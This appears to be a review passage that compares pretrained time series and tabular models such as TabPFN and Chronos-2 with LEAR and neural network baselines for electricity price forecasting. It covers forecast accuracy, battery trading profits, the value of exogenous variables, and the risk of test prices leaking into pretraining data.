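Only the three TabPFN models beat both baselines in every market. TabPFN-3's CRPS was 12% to 15% lower than the distributional network's, a difference significant at the 1% level in every market, and 16% to 25% lower than LEAR's. The gap with LEAR was smaller by MAE, at 11% to 21%, so part of LEAR's CRPS deficit comes from the added step that converts its point forecasts into distributions.

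Most of the other pretrained models were no better than the older methods. Chronos-2 outperformed the network only in Poland, and in Germany its MAE was slightly higher than LEAR's (16.13 against 15.93). TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2 did worse than both baselines in all three markets.

These baselines are strong but probably not the strongest available. TabPFN-3's MAE was 14% lower than the distributional network's in Germany and 12% lower in Spain, while El Mahtout and Ziel's ensembles beat a single DNN by 17% and 14%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the test periods and inputs differ and the distributional network already combined four versions. Testing TabPFN against those ensembles on the same days would show whether pretraining beats the best current models trained on one market's data.

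### What the forecasts earned

The ranking changed when Lipiecki and Weron used the forecasts to trade with a battery. The table gives total profits in euros over five years. The percentages set the price limits of quantile-based bids, and a lower percentage means a more cautious trader.

| Market and model | No price limits | 90% | 70% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, TabPFN-TS-3 | 132,716 | 125,903 | 105,989 | 85,416 |
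| Germany, TabPFN-3 | 131,919 | 121,026 | 99,013 | 80,768 |
| Germany, distributional network | 130,434 | 122,825 | 104,520 | 86,123 |
| Germany, LEAR | 128,843 | 115,036 | 92,585 | 74,324 |
| Spain, TabPFN-TS-3 | 64,595 | 61,242 | 51,716 | 42,150 |
| Spain, TabPFN-3 | 64,261 | 59,797 | 49,036 | 39,610 |
| Spain, distributional network | 63,183 | 59,894 | 53,749 | 46,714 |
| Spain, LEAR | 62,661 | 57,416 | 46,982 | 38,098 |

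Without price limits, the battery earned the most with a TabPFN model in every market, but the lead was small. In Germany, it earned €2,282 (1.7%) more over five years with TabPFN-TS-3 than with the distributional network, or about €460 a year.

At the 60% and 50% levels, the distributional network earned the most in all three markets. At the 50% level, it led TabPFN-TS-3 by only €707 in Germany but by 11% in Spain, where it led TabPFN-3 by 18%.

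These profits do not show that the network describes the risks better, because Hirsch and Ziel demonstrated that exaggerated uncertainty can also raise profits. The trade counts in Germany fit this explanation, since with limits at the 80% level the network completed more trades than TabPFN-3 despite its less accurate forecasts.

A trader could choose looser limits for TabPFN-TS-3. At the 70% level in Germany, it earned €105,989, far more than the network did at 50%, though with more risk. The study compares the models at equal percentages, but comparing them at equal risk would be fairer.

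The range of quantiles a model outputs can also affect its profit. TimesFM-2.5 earned €98,639 in Germany at both the 90% and the 80% level. The 90% level requires the 5% and 95% quantiles, but the lowest and highest quantiles TimesFM-2.5 outputs are 10% and 90%, so both levels presumably led to identical bids.

### Smaller comparisons and their baselines

*Assessing Time Series Foundation Models for Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Marchesi, Ballarino and Brusaferri, 2025) compared an earlier Moirai model with the distributional network in Belgium, Germany, Spain and part of Sweden over a year from October 2023. Moirai's zero-shot forecasts were promising but generally less accurate than the network's. Fine-tuning, or training the pretrained weights further on data from the target market, made the forecast probabilities more realistic. Exogenous variables helped little, and Marchesi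 and colleagues conclude that Moirai's architecture does not yet make full use of them.

The other evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Lipiecki and Weron review a 2026 study in which Lettner and colleagues tested Moirai and a Chronos variant on German prices from 2024. Fine-tuned versions had the best CRPS, but a well-configured network trained on that market came close and gained more consistently from extra inputs. Lettner and colleagues doubted that the modest improvement justified the extra computing.

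Obermeier and colleagues found that fine-tuning Chronos-2 on single series usually made its forecasts worse. They suggest the model may have overfitted or lost some of what it had learned in pretraining. Chronos-2's documentation recommends fine-tuning only on collections of about a hundred series or more.

PriceFM is a foundation model only for electricity prices. Yu and colleagues trained it on data from 38 European bidding zones, including demand, wind and solar forecasts and the connections between zones. According to Lipiecki and Weron, it was much better than naive forecasts in 2025 and moderately better than four general pretrained models and several networks designed for related series. This is some evidence that data from other markets can help even when a model already has the usual exogenous variables. But the models they list for comparison do not include LEAR or the distributional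 network, so the results do not show whether PriceFM beats a model fitted on one market.

ApolloPFN, a commercial tabular model trained on synthetic data, has also been tested on the five older benchmark datasets. It was about as accurate as an earlier TabPFN-TS and considerably more accurate than older Chronos and Moirai models. Lipiecki and Weron mention an automatic ARIMA and Prophet, a general-purpose forecasting program, among the test's classical baselines, but they don't mention LEAR or the DNN.

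The most favourable result for time series models comes from the FETS benchmark of Obermeier and colleagues. For its market data, Chronos-2 with exogenous variables had a median error of 0.308, compared with 0.462 for XGBoost, a decision tree method tuned for each series. (The error is an RMSE divided by the average absolute value of the series.) This is a large gap, but the test differs from day-ahead forecasting in several ways:

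- The market category mixes day-ahead prices with intraday prices, balancing prices and American prices.
- At 15-minute resolution, the test period for each series is about 47 days.
- Successive forecasts start 33 hours apart, so they begin at different times of day and mostly do not match the auction's schedule.
- The tree models were fitted once and never refitted, while the context of the pretrained models moved forward with every forecast.

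Obermeier and colleagues deliberately excluded statistical models and networks trained on single series from their comparison, so it includes neither LEAR nor the DNN.

### What exogenous variables are worth to a pretrained model

A pretrained model that receives only past prices cannot account for a forecast of low wind the next day. Pan and Ezzat measured how much this matters by running the same models with and without exogenous variables. Adding these variables significantly lowered the MAE of Chronos-2, by 13%, and of TabPFN-TS, by 15%. TOTO's MAE changed by half a percent, and TimesFM-2.5 did not improve.

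TimesFM's design probably explains the difference. The network forecasts from prices alone. An add-on then fits a linear regression of the network's past errors on the exogenous variables and adds the result to the forecast, so an extra gigawatt of wind changes the forecast by the same amount whatever the price of gas. In Pan and Ezzat's data, this correction lowered TimesFM's error by 14% in spike hours but raised it by 4% in other hours. In Obermeier and colleagues' market data, it raised the median error from 0.334 to 0.432.

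Chronos-2 relates the price series to the other series inside the network. Its error fell by 19% in spike hours and 11% in other hours. The recent past is least useful for predicting extreme prices, so it makes sense that forecasts of demand and solar output matter most in spike hours.

Written information may also improve forecasts. *TRACE* (Yi, Yuan and Lestas, 2026) pairs 7,300 daily cases of prices from five zones of an American market with official operational text that was available before the forecast. Adding the text to pretrained time series models reduced the pinball loss for high prices by a median of 7.4%. Using text from other days made the forecasts worse than using no text, so the improvement came from information about the particular day.

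### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Test | Exogenous variables for the pretrained models | Strongest baselines | Result for the pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornek and colleagues | 5 markets, 1 year | None | MSTL, elastic net on past prices | The best roughly matched MSTL |
| Marchesi and colleagues | 4 markets, 1 year | Yes, with little effect | Distributional network | Generally worse |
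| Lettner and colleagues | 1 market, 1 year | Yes | A network trained on that market | Slightly better after fine-tuning |
| Obermeier and colleagues | 54 energy datasets, about 7 weeks each for most | Mainly weather and calendar data | XGBoost, random forest | Better |
| Pan and Ezzat, 2025 data | 1 dataset, 1 year | Yes, and tested without | CING-LEAR | Chronos-2 better by 2% |
| Lipiecki and Weron | 3 markets, 5 years | Yes, except for Moirai-2 | Distributional network, averaged LEAR | Only TabPFN better everywhere |

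Differences in the models and baselines explain much of the disagreement. Pretrained models without exogenous variables have roughly matched good statistical methods that also lack them. Pretrained time series models with exogenous variables beat decision trees and plain LEAR, but they don't reliably beat the best models built for electricity prices. TabPFN has the clearest win over those specialized models, and that result comes from the longest test.

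The studies still conflict on whether Chronos-2 or TabPFN-TS is more accurate. In Pan and Ezzat's data, Chronos-2 had a 9% lower MAE than TabPFN-TS, whereas in Lipiecki and Weron's three markets the newer TabPFN-TS-3 had a 10% to 21% lower MAE than Chronos-2. Besides using different versions of TabPFN-TS, the studies supplied different amounts of history, about 12 weeks in Pan and Ezzat and four years in Lipiecki and Weron. TabPFN-TS infers relationships from the rows of a table, so it should gain a lot from data covering several winters. Neither study varied the amount of history, so this is only a plausible explanation.

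A single year may also be too short to settle such rankings, because LEAR and the DNN swapped ranks in Germany after the price crisis. Lipiecki and Weron report five-year totals, which are more robust but can hide such reversals. Results for each year would show whether TabPFN's lead depends on the crisis.

### Test prices in the pretraining data

A model pretrained on real data may already contain information about the prices it is supposed to forecast. The pretraining data may include the test prices themselves or, less obviously, related series from the same period. For example, a network trained on Belgian prices from 2022 has learned something about French prices that year, even if its data included no French prices. Developers do not always disclose their pretraining data.

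To reduce the risk of contamination, Pan and Ezzat chose 2025 for their second dataset because the known real-world pretraining data of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 are older. They could not establish the dates of TOTO's private data. TOTO was the best pretrained model on the 2014 prices but fell well behind Chronos-2 on the 2025 prices. Contamination would produce this pattern, but chance is an equally good explanation because the older test covered only 12 days.

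Obermeier and colleagues searched the disclosed pretraining collections for their 54 datasets and found none of them. They then repeated the comparison on the datasets least likely to have leaked. Chronos-2 still had a lower median error (0.38) than XGBoost (0.46).

Synthetic pretraining data avoid both kinds of leak, so two results in Lipiecki and Weron are reassuring. TabPFN, the most accurate model, was pretrained without any real prices. And the version of Chronos-2 trained only on synthetic data did slightly better than the standard version in Germany and Poland. If leaked prices had inflated the standard version's accuracy much, it should have been ahead. The standard version was ahead by 2% in Spain, the only country whose data from the European grid operators' platform Obermeier and colleagues found in the disclosed collections. However, that gap is too small to show that leaked prices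 helped.

Models trained on synthetic data can still benefit from hindsight, because developers compare design choices on public benchmarks, some of which include electricity prices. TabPFN-3 came out in May 2026, after the test period had ended. This concern is weaker for TabPFN-2, which dates from January 2025 and still had a CRPS 10% to 11% below the distributional network's.

The cleanest solution is to collect forecasts before the prices exist. Obermeier and colleagues describe TS-Arena, a live platform that does this with an initial focus on energy. It does not yet support exogenous variables or include standard machine learning baselines, so it cannot repeat the comparison that matters most for electricity prices.

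### What TabPFN means for the case for simple models

TabPFN has between 11 and 58 million weights, and it beat a regression with about 250 coefficients per hour on four years of data. This is consistent with the view that scarce, noisy data favour simple models, because that view concerns how much a forecaster must estimate from the market's own history. TabPFN fits no weights to that history, since they were fixed before it received any prices, whereas the distributional network has to fit about 400,000 weights to 1,449 days.

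TabPFN's forecasts still depend on those 1,449 days, so some estimation error remains. The assumptions it learned from the synthetic tables about which relationships are likely limit that error. LEAR also relies on assumptions, but its linear form rules out interactions such as the one between wind and gas prices. TabPFN allows such interactions where the data support them, so it can have less bias than LEAR without the estimation error of a network trained from scratch.

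On this reading, small datasets favour models whose assumptions are strong and suit the task, and linearity is only one such assumption. Mitra's assumptions may have been less suitable. Like TabPFN, it learned from synthetic tables, many of them generated by decision trees, and it was barely better than LEAR in Germany and Poland. Trees predict in steps and cannot extend a trend beyond the prices they were fitted on, which may have hurt Mitra's forecasts in a period of record prices. Mitra also had a year less context than TabPFN, so the synthetic data may not be the only reason for its weaker results.

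Simple models still have some practical advantages. LEAR's coefficients show which inputs drive a forecast, and its software is free. Companies need a paid licence to use TabPFN-3 or TabPFN-TS-3 commercially, but TabPFN-2 has no such restriction and was nearly as accurate.

Lipiecki and Weron always supplied about four years of history. The decisive experiment for small datasets would be to shorten that history step by step and see whether TabPFN's lead over LEAR grows. Quarter-hourly prices would suit this test because their history is short.
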